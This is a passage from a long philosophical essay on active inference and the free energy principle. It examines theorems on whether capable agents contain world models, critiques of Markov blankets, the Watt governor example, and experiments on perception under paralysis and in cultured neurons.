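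The beliefs may still be trivial, and Virgo and colleagues stress that these beliefs depend partly on the observer's choices. They also discuss the older idea of interpreting a system as a Bayesian filter, which requires only that the system's state change in response to inputs. They point out that such a system does not have to be an agent.

### Proofs that capable agents contain world models

More recent theorems assume a much more demanding kind of competence. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as an estimate of how likely each next state is, given the present state and the agent's action. Others use the term more loosely, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among the things it can mean.

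Their theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, fixed rules and at least two actions, where every state can be reached from every other. The agent must see the state fully and act without randomness. It must also be able to pursue goals made up of several subgoals in order, and its success rate on every such goal up to some length must be at least a set fraction of the best possible agent's.

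In the proof, the agent's choices reveal what it knows. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 70 per cent of pushes. An experimenter lets it choose between opening the door at most *r* times in the next 100 pushes and opening it more than *r* times. The robot has to commit to one goal with its first action. The best choice is "more than" when *r* is 69 or less and "at most" when it is 70 or more. By raising *r* and noting where the robot switches, the experimenter can infer that the door opens about 70 per cent of the time, without looking inside the robot or watching it push.

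The robot doesn't have to be very good at this. According to the theorem's error bound, if it can handle goals with 101 subgoals but succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent, its choices still reveal the probability to within about 9 percentage points. With 1,001 subgoals, the error is at most about 3 points.

But Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that only pursues goals for the next step can be optimal without knowing any of these probabilities. In *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, Nayebi (2026) gives the example of a thermostat, which can do its job by switching the heating on below a set point and off above it.

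Richens and colleagues also tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to produce more capable agents. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's conditions. The researchers could still recover the environment's probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents could handle longer goals.

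Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see everything. For the random agents, the permitted shortfall from the best possible success rate has to be below one half. In the door example, a robot that tossed a coin between the two goals, then pursued the chosen one perfectly, would always do at least half as well as the best agent, yet we could learn nothing from its choices.

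*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only that the agent do well on average over a set of tests, and turns each test into a bet on what will follow a sequence of actions. If an outcome has a probability of 80 per cent, betting on it wins four times as often as betting against it, so a wrong bet loses three quarters of the achievable success rate. An agent that loses an average of 5 per cent of the achievable success rate on such bets can therefore bet the wrong way at most about 7 per cent of the time.

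The bets also show what the agent has to remember. Suppose two patients look the same today, but one took an effective drug yesterday and will probably recover, while the other will probably get worse. An agent that has forgotten who took the drug must bet the same way on both, so it will probably lose one of the bets.

However, simple bets don't reveal exact probabilities, since an agent should bet the same way whether it puts the chance of an outcome at 60 per cent or 90. To recover the exact probabilities, Nayebi has the agent choose between each bet and lotteries with known odds. The tests must also include some outcomes with chances well above 50 per cent and others well below it, or an agent could do well by guessing or by always giving the same answer. The tests show only that the agent has the knowledge they test for.

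### Why a model need not come with an agent

Richens and colleagues see their result as support for theories such as active inference, which assume that agents have world models. It does support that assumption, at least for agents that can pursue long and varied goals. But the no-spectator reading depends on the converse, that anything with a world model must act. This doesn't follow from their result, just as knowing how chess pieces move doesn't mean that a person plays chess.

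Richens and colleagues explain that a planner can work out a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, from a goal and a world model, and that their method can work out the model from the policy and the goal. A model alone doesn't determine a policy, because the same knowledge of the sticky door would serve a robot whose goal was to open it, a robot whose goal was to keep it shut, and a clerk who only had to report how often it opens.

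By their definition, a system can have a world model without being an agent. In the experiment, their method took an agent's choices and returned a table of 2,000 probabilities, one for each combination of state, action and next state. A program that looked up and reported entries in this table would have a world model, but it would have no goals and would do nothing to reach any of the 20 states. They describe passive oracles, systems that answer questions without acting, as "essentially world models", and cite Bengio and colleagues' scientist AI as a proposal of this kind.

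Nayebi's proof for partly hidden environments comes even closer to describing a spectator. The system bets through a separate signal that has no effect on the environment, and the test fixes all its other actions. Nayebi treats the signal as a harmless simplification, on the grounds that any agent could privately commit to a plan before acting. But a spectator who bet well on the results of other people's actions would pass the same tests, and the theorem would imply that she had the same predictive knowledge.

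A defender could say that someone must have acted to produce the results a modeler learns from. That is true of the agents in Richens and colleagues' experiment, although the actions in their training records were random. The theorem applies however an agent was trained, so it cannot settle whether a modeler has to learn by acting.

It may also be easy to turn a system that only models the world into an agent. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model is enough to find good policies for any well-defined goal, with no further experience of the environment. Someone would still have to supply the goal and a planner to pursue it.

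## Is the inference in the system or only in the description?

The storm lamp in the last section met the theory's definition of a thing with apparent agency, although it was only a switch connected to a pressure sensor. Cases like this have led critics to suspect that active inference is just a new set of names for the parts of ordinary machinery. If they are right, learning that a system "perceives" and "acts" in the theory's sense tells us very little about it.

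### The steam-engine governor

The Watt governor keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed. Two heavy balls hang on arms from a spindle, which the engine's flywheel turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise, which partly closes the steam valve. The engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens again, until the arms settle at an angle where the steam matches the load. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used this example to challenge the idea that minds must work like computers, since the governor regulates the engine without computing anything.

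Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, described the governor as an active inference agent. Their equations have the same form as those for the body that expects to be at 37 degrees. The observation is the angle of the arms, and the expectation is the angle at which they settle. The generative model also contains a parameter, α, for how quickly the arms should return to that angle.

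Suppose the arms should settle at 40 degrees and a burst of steam has pushed them up to 44. With both precisions set to 1, an agent with an α of 1 would believe that the arms were at 42 degrees, and one with an α of 3 would believe they were at 40.4. Baltieri and colleagues make α so large that the belief stays at 40 whatever the arms do. The equation for perception then has no work left to do, and they drop it. The equation for action remains:

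change in a = (dy/da) × s × (40 − y).

Here *y* is the angle of the arms and *s* is the precision of the governor's "senses". Engineers already have an equation for how the engine's speed changes near its steady state. To reproduce it, Baltieri and colleagues set dy/da to the sine of the settled angle. They set *s* to a constant relating the engine's torque to the height of the balls, divided by the flywheel's inertia (its resistance to changes in speed). The two equations are then identical, and the labels fall as follows:

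| In the machine | In the description |
|---|---|
| Angle of the arms | Observation |
| Angle at which they settle | Prior expectation |
| Torque constant divided by flywheel inertia | Precision of the senses |
| Speed of the engine | Action |
| No moving part | Belief |

Some of these labels are rather odd. Fitting a flywheel with twice the inertia halves the precision, which supposedly means that the governor gives its sensory input half as much weight, even though its arms have not changed. Baltieri and colleagues also point out that one could equally treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment.

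They conclude that looking for the generative model inside the governor is a category mistake, because the person describing the machine assumes the model's noise terms and its enormous α. They compare the mistake to saying that an electron calculates its distance from another electron and then works out how hard to push. McGregor and colleagues similarly argued that nothing is "agentive" in the equations for the simulated creature that followed a chemical around a ring. The equations would fit any two systems that affect each other, and the theorist supplies the cognitive interpretation.

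A redescription can still be useful. Physicists can work out the path of a thrown ball by comparing all the paths it might take, even though the ball makes no such comparison. Baltieri and colleagues similarly value active inference as mathematics that connects results from control theory, biology and psychology. But the governor shows that we can describe a system as an active inference agent without any evidence that it infers.

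### The derivation from 2013

Friston makes a more ambitious argument in *Life as we know it* (2013), starting from physics instead of from an agent. He tried to show that the internal states of anything with a Markov blanket will appear to infer what is outside the blanket. If the argument worked, the inference would follow from the system's dynamics, and nobody would have to choose the labels.

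Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, break the argument into six steps and find that three fail. They also find that writers on the principle had treated two definitions of a blanket as equivalent. One definition requires that the inside and the outside do not directly influence each other. The other requires that someone who knows the present state of the blanket can learn nothing more about the outside by looking inside.

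Neither definition implies the other. In one counterexample, each of the four sets of states has a single variable, and every influence that the first definition allows has a strength of −2/3. If we hold the blanket fixed, the inside and the outside are still correlated at about 0.15, because earlier events in the blanket affected both and its present state does not preserve all the information about those events. In a second counterexample, the inside and the outside influence each other directly, but the effects cancel, so the two look independent.

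The three faulty steps fail even when both definitions hold:

1. Friston rewrites the motion of the internal and active states as if each set responded only to how probability changes along its own variables. This leaves out a circulating part of the motion, called solenoidal flow, which resembles water going round a plughole instead of down it. In general, this flow can link the sets.
2. He then claims that the internal states encode some belief about the outside, and that internal and active states move downhill on the resulting free energy. Biehl and colleagues construct systems for which no such belief exists.
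3. Finally, he claims that the belief, where it exists, must equal the correct posterior. His reason is that the divergence between them has no slope, so it must be at its minimum of zero. But a plateau has no slope either, and it can be at any height.

The last failure is the most serious, because Friston called the process "inference" on the grounds that the belief ends up correct. Biehl and colleagues show that the belief can be arbitrarily far from correct.

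Their critique does not affect models that assume a free-energy-minimising agent from the start, such as the agents in the mountain-car and maze tasks. Researchers can still judge those models by how well they work or fit behaviour. The critique also leaves open whether a better derivation is possible. In later versions, the belief depends on the most likely internal state given the blanket, instead of the actual internal state. Biehl and colleagues treat this as a different theory, and doubt that the belief is then really inside the system. If the chip in the sealed box miscopies one in ten readings from the sensor on the lid, then on the newer account the box's belief about the sun depends on what the chip would probably register, even when it has registered the opposite.

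### Friston's reply

Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, accept some of these points but say that none undermines the principle. They admit that early versions left out an important condition. The principle applies only when a blanket in the second sense arises because certain direct influences are missing, so both definitions have to hold.

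They also accept that the belief may be far from the correct posterior, but reply that the distance doesn't matter as long as it is constant. Free energy then has the same slope as surprisal everywhere, so the system moves the same way whether it follows free energy or surprisal. They add that nothing guarantees a constant distance.

This protects the equations but weakens the interpretation. Suppose the correct belief about the temperature outside is a bell curve with a standard deviation of one degree. We could read the internal states as encoding that curve, or as encoding one with the same width centred ten degrees too high. Under the second reading, the divergence from the correct belief is always 50 nats, so its slope, and therefore the system's motion, is the same as under the first. We cannot learn which belief the system has by watching it move, which is what we would expect if the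 belief belonged to the description.

Friston and colleagues come close to saying that the inference is only in the description. In their reply, they write that the free energy principle is not a claim that the systems it describes minimise variational free energy, only that one can always read them as approximating a kind of approximate inference. Even this reading holds only on average, much as researchers have to average many brain recordings to find the response to a single kind of sound. Lancelot Da Costa, who co-wrote the reply, recalls in his doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), that when he first worked with Friston the principle was "a physicist's intuition" without rigorous foundations, although Friston had made considerable progress towards them.

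### How many systems meet the conditions?

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) tested the conditions on very simple systems, in which a few variables influence each other weakly and linearly, with some random noise. Very few of these systems met the conditions. To remove the unwanted solenoidal flow, every influence between two sets of states needed an equal influence in return. Because the principle does not let internal states directly influence sensory states, sensory states could not directly influence internal states either.

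Biehl and colleagues found the same problem in a later version of the theory, and questioned whether "sensory" is still the right word for such states. Friston and colleagues accept this arrangement in a simple cell, whose active filaments lie between its surface and its interior. It is harder to accept for an animal, in which signals travel from the eyes to the brain without passing through the muscles.

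A second problem is that, even in systems that qualify, the slope of free energy gives only the average direction of change over all the times the blanket is in a given state. What a particular system does next also depends on its history. In one of Aguilera and colleagues' examples, the system spirals in towards a resting point while the average points away from it, so a correct average can still be a poor guide to what the system does.

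In the weakly coupled systems, the actual change matched the average only when the system had no noise and observed its surroundings without affecting them. Even a tiny amount of noise made the two diverge. The match therefore occurred in a system that perceives without acting, although the theory ties perception to action. But this result is of limited help to such a system, because a one-way influence breaks the symmetry condition.

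Replying in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) accepts that these derivations are largely correct and that the version based on momentary states is unsuitable for certain simple systems. He conjectures that a version based on whole paths will do better. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) say that Aguilera and colleagues misinterpret surprisal and free energy, but credit them with improving understanding of the principle's scope.

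The definitions of inert, active and strange particles already use whole paths. This resolves the first counterexample, because the blanket's complete history includes the earlier events that left traces on both sides. But the storm lamp also meets these path-based definitions, so although they make the labels more consistent, they don't show that the labels are more than labels.

### Blankets as tools and blankets as boundaries

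The idea of a Markov blanket comes from statistics. Suppose that in a forecaster's model, air pressure affects rain only by affecting cloud. Once she knows how cloudy it is, learning the pressure doesn't change her estimate of the chance of rain. Cloud is then a blanket between pressure and rain in her model, but nobody would call it the edge of an object.

Bruineberg, Dolega, Dewhurst and colleagues (2021), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, call this a *Pearl blanket*, after the computer scientist Judea Pearl. If the forecaster adds humidity to her model, the Pearl blanket around rain may change even though the weather has not. A *Friston blanket* is supposed to be a real boundary between an organism and its surroundings, like a cell's membrane, which doesn't move when a biologist changes her model. They argue that writers on the free energy principle often treat Pearl blankets as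 if they were Friston blankets.

"The Emperor's New Markov Blankets" distinguishes two research programmes. In *inference with a model*, scientists use a model containing a Markov blanket to make inferences about a system. In *inference within a model*, the system itself has the blanket and makes inferences about its surroundings. Only the second programme could show where a mind ends or whether an organism infers, but it needs further philosophical premises that the success of the mathematics cannot supply.

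Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, rejects both distinctions. He says the two blankets are the same mathematical object in different settings, just as the number 1 has no numbers between it and 2 among the whole numbers but infinitely many among the real numbers. He also takes an instrumentalist view of science, on which all models are literally false and serve as useful fictions. On that view, describing a system as if it inferred is just another way for scientists to model it, so there is no deep difference between inference with a model and inference within one.

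The philosopher Marco Facchin argues in *There is no “inference within a model”* that no instrumentalist version of the second programme is viable.

Ramstead's position is coherent, but it fits poorly with his 2019 claim, made with Kirchhoff and Friston, that perception and action "cannot be pulled apart". If the model is a useful fiction, he can say at most that the fiction doesn't separate them. Someone else could model the same animal with a separate estimator and controller, and that model might be just as useful. An instrumentalist could prefer the undivided model because it predicts more, but he would need to compare the two models' predictions.

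### The Markov blanket trick

In a related objection in 2021, Vicente Raja and colleagues described the free energy principle as a modelling method that relies on a trick. Once a theorist has drawn a Markov blanket around part of a system, that part will look as if it infers the causes of whatever disturbs it. They argued that some interesting systems have no such blanket. A candle flame, for example, keeps its shape while the gas in it constantly changes, and it is hard to say which states form its boundary.

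Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, agrees that the principle is at its core a modelling method, and that it would not apply to a system without a blanket. But he denies that there are many such systems. Sakthivadivel had since proved that in systems with many variables, most of which do not affect each other directly, the probability of finding a blanket approaches 1 as the number of variables grows. These are "soft" blankets, which let a little influence through. An index of how far they are from a perfect blanket tends to zero as the system grows. Ramstead thinks soft blankets may also accommodate things like flames.

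This is a good answer to the objection that the principle leaves things out, but it makes it harder to answer the objection that the principle only relabels what systems do as inference. If essentially every large system has a Markov blanket, having one cannot distinguish things that infer from things that do not.

Another of Ramstead's arguments also supports both sides. Raja and colleagues had said that scientists could use other methods instead, such as the maximum entropy principle, which picks the least committed probability distribution that fits the known facts. Ramstead replies that the two are equivalent, because one can always convert a model of the beliefs inside a thing into a maximum entropy model of the whole system as seen from outside. He takes this to show that the belief model is the best available, given what we know. But if we can translate every statement about the system's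 beliefs into one that does not mention them, and back again, the mathematics gives us no reason to think the beliefs are really there.

### Being a model and having one

Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) offer a more promising way to separate the governor from the brain in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*. They say that the governor *is* a model of its environment from an observer's point of view, whereas a brain that uses a generative model to predict its sensations *has* a model. Having a model may be what makes it possible to imagine things or to consider what would have happened otherwise.

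They also propose a test, under which scientists can reasonably say that a system has a model if this hypothesis leads to testable predictions they would not otherwise have made. They treat the difference as a matter of degree, and warn that even a successful hypothesis of this kind remains a model of the system.

The governor fails the test because its active inference equation predicts nothing new. Baltieri and colleagues chose their assumptions to make it match the equation engineers already had. Predictive coding has a better chance of passing because it can be tested in animals. An experimenter can silence the feedback from higher levels of an animal's visual cortex and see whether its cells stop responding weakly to long bars, as most of the units in Rao and Ballard's network did when its feedback was removed.

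This test does not require the system to act. Suppose someone finds a sealed program that receives pressure readings and displays the chance of rain. If she assumes that it has a model of weather fronts, she can predict what it will display for a sequence of readings it has never received, and which forecasts will change if she alters one part of its memory. These predictions would fail if the program merely looked up past days in a table. If they succeeded, she would have the same kind of evidence that the program has a model as she could have for an animal.

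### Neural networks as active inference

In *Canonical neural networks perform active inference* (2022), Takuya Isomura, Hideaki Shimazaki and Friston proved that one can interpret a broad class of neural networks as active inference agents. In these networks, the neurons' firing and the changes in their connections both reduce the same cost function. A later signal, such as one indicating a reward, adjusts how much the recent changes count.

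The proof matches this cost function term by term with the variational free energy of an agent in a partially observed decision problem. Connection strengths correspond to the agent's beliefs about how hidden states produce observations, and the neurons' firing thresholds correspond to its priors. The paper also simulates a network of this kind learning to get through a maze.

The result is more impressive than the governor example because it covers networks that nobody designed with free energy in mind. But it relies on the same kind of matching, and it shows only that some generative model exists under which the network's behaviour counts as inference, not that the model is a good one. Statisticians have long known that nearly any sensible decision rule is optimal for someone with suitable priors; for example, always forecasting rain is optimal for someone certain that it will rain.

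The labels have more content if they lead to experiments. In 2023, Isomura and colleagues grew rat neurons in a dish and stimulated them electrically with mixtures of two hidden signals. Over time, some neurons came to respond mainly to one signal and some to the other. The researchers used early recordings to predict how the connections would change later. They also used drugs to make the neurons more or less excitable, which should alter their priors, and this disrupted the neurons' sorting of the two signals.

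This comes much closer to passing Seth and colleagues' test. A sceptic could rightly say that the cost function alone would have given the same predictions, since for these networks it is equal to free energy. But thinking of excitability as a prior may have suggested which experiment to do. The neurons could not change the stimulation they received, so if they did infer the hidden signals, they did it without acting on them.

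### When the description fits almost everything

If a rain-forecasting program is an agent because it has a Markov blanket and anything with a Markov blanket fits the equations of active inference, then the governor is an agent too, and so is the engine if we swap the labels. But we don't worry that a steam engine will deceive its operators or resist being switched off. If the program is an agent only in this sense, "every world modeler acts" is true, but we learn almost nothing about agency from it, and Bengio and colleagues can accept it and still build their scientist AI.

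A defender can give the claim more content by restricting which systems it covers. She could require that the system infer its own actions, as strange particles do, although this would still include the storm lamp. She could instead require an asymmetry between an agent and its environment, an option that Baltieri and colleagues mention and that Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009. This might explain why the governor is a better candidate than the engine. But it fits badly with Aguilera and colleagues' finding that, at least in simple systems, the free energy principle requires the two sides to influence each other symmetrically. She could also require that the system have a model, or that it select its outputs for their expected effects.

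With any serious restriction, whether a given world modeler is an agent becomes an open question. The forecasting program may have a model, but nothing in its equations selects a forecast because of the effects the forecast will have. A defender who thinks that the program must do so anyway, or that it could never have acquired a good model without acting, needs evidence about how such systems learn and behave. Having a Markov blanket isn't evidence of either, because systems that meet her restriction and systems that don't both have one.

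## Do experiments show that perceiving requires acting?

Experiments on people and living neurons can test whether perception depends on action, but the dependence could take several forms. An animal might have to act while it is growing up in order to perceive normally later. It might have to act at the moment it perceives. Or acting might only make its perception faster or more accurate. For example, someone who learned the alphabet by tracing letters with her finger can later read without tracing, although a finger on the page may still help her keep her place.

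On the no-spectator reading, nothing perceives unless it acts, so evidence that acting merely helps cannot support it.

### A face that vanishes

In 2001, Yoram Bonneh and colleagues described an illusion they named *motion-induced blindness*. When someone stares at a dot while a pattern moves across the screen, a motionless object off to one side can vanish from her view for several seconds, even though its image still reaches her retina.

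In *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) set out a plan to use this illusion to test a hypothesis drawn from active inference, that what a person is conscious of can change only if active inference takes place. They summarize the hypothesis as "to see is to look" and leave open whether consciousness also needs something else.

The experiment is part of INTREPID, an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree on experiments in advance and put their predictions on record. Friston leads the active inference side. Giulio Tononi leads the side for integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with the structure of causes and effects within a system. Cyriel Pennartz leads the side for neurorepresentationalism, which holds that conscious experience arises as the brain combines simple features into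 richer representations. According to the University of Amsterdam's *INTREPID* page, movement is important but not essential in Pennartz's theory.

Each participant stares at a central dot while a pattern of crosses rotates across the screen. A grey photograph of a face appears 9 degrees away from the dot, roughly the width of a fist at arm's length. She presses a button when the face has completely vanished, and within a second the dot changes colour. In the active condition, the colour change is her cue to look where she last saw the face. In the passive condition, she keeps her eyes on the dot while the computer moves the whole display, bringing the face to the centre of her gaze. The display follows the path of an eye movement from an earlier active trial, so the image should cross her retina in much the same way in both conditions. She presses the button again as soon as she sees the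 face.

A second experiment adds an invisible circle around the face. When the participant's gaze crosses the circle, the computer removes the face. It widens the circle after trials when she saw the face come back and narrows it after trials when she did not, until she sees the face about half the time. If moving her eyes helps her see, the circle should end up wider in the active condition. She also judges whether a picture shows the face she saw, as a check on her reports.

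Robinson and colleagues plan to stop at 55 participants, aged 18 to 45, with laboratories in Melbourne and Jena running the experiments in parallel. They chose this number to have at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fairly large effect. The three theories make these predictions for the first experiment:

| Theory | Will the face reappear sooner in the active condition? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
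| Active inference | Yes | High |
| Neurorepresentationalism | Yes, or no difference | Medium |
| Integrated information theory | Yes, or no difference | Low |

If the face reappears no sooner in the active condition, Robinson and colleagues will treat this as strong evidence against their hypothesis. An earlier reappearance will be weaker evidence for it, because that result is also compatible with both rival accounts. Suppose the probability of an earlier reappearance is 90 per cent under active inference and 60 per cent under a rival. That result would then favour active inference by only 1.5 to 1, while any other result would favour the rival by 4 to 1.

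*Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (Corcoran, Haun and colleagues, 2025), a review that the leaders of all three theories co-wrote with others, considers whether a prediction bears on the core of a theory or on its auxiliary assumptions. This prediction is auxiliary for the two rivals because neither makes a core claim about eye movements, so both could probably survive any result. A failed prediction would count more against active inference, and this greater testability is to its credit.

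The researchers will discard any trial in which a participant reports the face more than a second after the cue. Their hypothesis predicts longer delays in the passive condition, so this rule could remove some of the delays they are looking for. If the experiment finds no difference, supporters of the hypothesis could use the rule to explain that away.

Data collection was under way when the plan appeared in December 2025, but no results had appeared by the end of November 2026.

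### Would a faster reappearance show that action is necessary?

Robinson and colleagues expect people to see the face in the passive condition too, but later. The experiment therefore tests a weaker claim they derive from the hypothesis, which is that conscious content changes more slowly when there is less active inference or when the person is less sure what her action will reveal. A positive result would show that eye movements help people see the face, but not that people need them to see it.

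It would also be hard to tell what had caused a faster reappearance in the active condition. People usually attend to a place before moving their eyes there, and preparing to move may make them more alert. The researchers will measure pupil size and heartbeat to adjust for such differences. On the other hand, the brain discounts some visual signals during an eye movement, much as it dampens touch when the hand moves. This should slow people down in the active condition, so a faster reappearance would be more impressive.

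Besides, the experiment is about conscious content, whereas the theory uses "perception" to mean inferring hidden causes. Such inference can continue without conscious awareness, even during motion-induced blindness. In 2004, Leila Montaser-Kouhsari and colleagues showed people striped patterns that vanished in this way. The invisible stripes still made them less sensitive afterwards to stripes with the same tilt, so their visual systems had evidently registered the tilt.

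### When attention counts as action

According to the strong version of the hypothesis, conscious content cannot change at all without active inference. To test this, an experimenter would have to stop a participant's active inference completely and see whether they still noticed anything new. Robinson and colleagues point out that this "may be impossible without rendering them wholly unconscious".

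The difficulty comes from how broadly some researchers define active inference. Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues include covert mental actions, such as directing attention, alongside eye movements in *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (2024). Robinson and colleagues go further and include nearly any policy-guided control over the precision of signals in the brain. In this sense, a participant who keeps her eyes still but starts to notice the edge of the screen has acted. Even a difference in alertness may count as mental action, although the rival theories would treat it as a separate influence on consciousness.

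The hypothesis could have counterexamples, because Robinson and colleagues don't count interpretation, imagery or the brain's ordinary top-down predictions, which need no policy, as active inference. For example, a line drawing of a cube can seem to face down to the left and then, a few seconds later, up to the right. The drawing stays the same, and people can't stop the flips for long however hard they try. If the brain is just reinterpreting the lines, conscious content has changed without active inference, which contradicts the hypothesis. The flips are consistent with the hypothesis if the brain has chosen to sample different parts of the drawing.

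In 2019, Thomas Parr and colleagues favoured an explanation of the second kind for a related effect, binocular rivalry, in which each eye receives a different picture and people see the two alternately. They treated the alternation as the result of mental actions that reduce uncertainty. This is a reasonable model, but an experimenter would need a way to tell a covert choice from an unchosen change of interpretation. Otherwise, supporters can always infer the mental action from the change in experience that it is supposed to explain.

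The same problem arises with studies that seem to separate attention from consciousness. Robinson and colleagues think it plausible that active inference could accommodate them, because its conception of attention is so broad, but they accept that no one has yet made the full case. Whyte and colleagues acknowledge that the wider framework is novel for its generality rather than for unique predictions, and that many narrower models are consistent with it or equivalent to it.

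Extending "action" to attention also weakens the link between perceiving and affecting the world. Suppose a weather program receives a hundred streams of readings but has time to process only ten, and picks the ten that should be most informative. It has acted covertly and has something like a policy, but its choice changes only its own estimate of the weather. If perception requires action only in this sense, a perceiver could still be unable to change anything outside itself, and would have no reason to want to.

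### Awake and unable to move

Experimenters can remove overt movement much more easily than attention. In 1947, the anaesthetist Scott Smith let his colleagues paralyse him with d-tubocurarine, a purified form of the arrow poison curare. Doctors were beginning to use the drug in surgery, and nobody was sure whether it dulled the mind as well as relaxing the muscles. His colleagues gave him about two and a half times the dose that stops a person breathing, and ventilated him. He stayed fully conscious and could later describe what had happened around him.

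George Topulos, Robert Lansing and Robert Banzett reached the same conclusion in 1993. *How Thinking is Not Like Dancing* (2010) quotes their finding that complete paralysis caused no observable impairment of consciousness, sensation, memory or thought. Their participants answered questions promptly, corrected an experimenter who misunderstood them, and later recalled particular events in the room. They must have kept the use of some muscles in order to signal. Even so, they became aware of new events while almost completely unable to move.

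Aizawa (2010), in *Consciousness*, uses such cases against the philosopher Alva Noë, who holds that consciousness depends on a whole organism in action. If seeing is an activity of exploring the world, it is hard to explain how someone who cannot explore anything can see. Aizawa raises the same problem with locked-in syndrome, in which people are conscious but almost totally paralysed.

In 2007 Noë denied that he and the psychologist Kevin O'Regan had ever claimed that people must move to have experiences. He wrote that what matters is their implicit knowledge of how their sensations would change if they did move. O'Regan compares a motionless perceiver to an explorer asleep in her tent, who is still an explorer. Aizawa finds some passages in Noë's work that require movement and others that require only the knowledge. But he accepts that Noë has argued most extensively for the weaker view,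 that a perceiver must have certain skills but need not be using them.

On the weaker view, perception may depend on action during development but not in the moment. Paralysing adults cannot test this, because they have spent decades learning what their movements do. Noë appeals instead to "experiential blindness", in which people's senses work but they cannot perceive normally. One of his examples is people who can make little sense of what they see after surgeons remove cataracts they have had since birth. Aizawa and Fred Adams object that these are cases of damaged senses, since a visual system that has never received clear images may not develop properly. *Experiential blindness revisited* (2010) grants that the objection exposes limitations in Noë's theory but maintains that perception and action are interdependent. The cataract cases can't settle this, because these people could move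 all along and lacked only clear images.

### Trying to look with paralysed eyes

The most informative study of vision under paralysis is *Visual experiences during paralysis* (Whitham, Fitzgibbon and colleagues, 2011). The researchers completely paralysed six awake volunteers, mainly to record brain waves without interference from the muscles. They held the volunteers' eyelids open with a soft probe and used electrodes around the eyes to confirm that the eyes were not moving. Vision seemed normal to all six, although one had blurred or double vision from shifted contact lenses, and one noticed partial fading in parts of the scene.

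With the lights on, the volunteers tried to look back and forth between two experimenters standing to their left and right. Four of them saw whichever face they tried to look at as clearly as if they were looking straight at it. This clarity was probably an illusion, since the outer retina cannot pick up so much detail. Whitham and colleagues asked the last three volunteers to read a printed sentence. One could read only a few words in the middle, another could read nothing, and the displaced contact lenses spoiled the third attempt.

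In the dark, four volunteers saw a small light move when they tried to shift their gaze, although neither the light nor their eyes moved. Three could steer this apparent movement at will and draw circles, triangles and even a spiral with it, though a signature proved too difficult.

The word "action" can cover both moving the eyes and trying to move them, and these results separate the two. People can see, and what they see can change, when their eyes are unable to move, so vision in the moment does not require overt eye movement. But trying to move their eyes changed what most of the volunteers saw, which suggests that commands to the eye muscles affect perception even when the muscles don't respond. This second finding fits active inference fairly well, but it also supports the existence of an efference copy, which active inference theorists have tried to do without. Only one volunteer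 saw the whole scene move with the lights on, and Whitham and colleagues suggest that a strong, unchanging image usually overrides the copy.

The evidence is limited. The volunteers knew the scientific background, and they described their experiences only after the researchers had sedated them and let the paralysis wear off. Schuller, Voss and Barry (2024), in *Awake Total Neuromuscular Blockade as Experienced by Anesthesiologist Volunteers*, still call the experience "underinvestigated", although the paralysing drugs have been in clinical use for more than 70 years. The drugs also leave the heart and the muscles of the pupil working, so they do not stop everything that active inference could count as action. But every one of these studies found that paralysed people remain conscious of their surroundings.

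### Images held still on the retina

Another kind of experiment appears to show that vision requires eye movements. Even when someone fixes her gaze on a point, her eyes drift and make tiny jumps, which keep shifting the image across her retina. In the early 1950s, researchers in Britain and the United States cancelled these shifts by attaching small mirrors to contact lenses, so that a projected image moved exactly with the eye. Fine lines faded within seconds, though they often returned for a while before fading again. The shadows of the blood vessels inside the eye are normally invisible for the same reason, since they also move with the retina.

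The eye needs a changing image to keep seeing, but the viewer doesn't have to cause the change. In 1959, Robert Ditchburn and colleagues held an image still on the retina, then moved it themselves, and found that some of these movements made the faded image visible again. Flickering the light can also bring a faded image back. Someone whose eyes were completely paralysed might be expected to go blind to anything stationary, but if she were watching a busy street, the movement there would still change the image on her retina.

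Parr and colleagues offer a different explanation for a milder kind of fading, in which a faint patch to one side disappears while someone stares at a dot. They suggest that the brain becomes less certain of an object it has stopped sampling. This could be partly right, and it would explain why looking around brings the patch back. But any new evidence about the patch should reduce the uncertainty, whether it comes from an eye movement or from an experimenter moving the screen.

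Only one of Whitham and colleagues' six volunteers reported fading, which is surprising if their eyes were perfectly still. Perhaps the pulse or the ventilator moved their heads slightly, or the people in front of them moved. Fading results from how the retina responds to constant light, and a digital camera on a tripod can keep photographing the same wall without the image fading.

### Cultured neurons that could not act

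In a 2023 experiment by Isomura and colleagues, cultured rat neurons learned to tell two hidden signals apart. The neurons came from the brains of embryos, so they had almost no history of movement, unlike adults who cannot move now but did for most of their lives.

Each signal could be on or off, and the researchers delivered mixtures of the two once a second through 32 electrodes. Half the electrodes followed the first signal three quarters of the time and the second signal otherwise. The other half had the opposite proportions. The task is like separating two voices at a party using recordings from 32 microphones, without knowing which microphones were near which speaker.

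If only the first signal is on, about 12 of the 16 electrodes that favour it will deliver a pulse, along with about 4 of the other 16. This pattern is about 43 million times more likely if only the first signal is on than if only the second is, so anyone who knew which electrodes belonged together could be nearly certain which signal was on. The neurons were not given this grouping and could only have learned it from the pulses.

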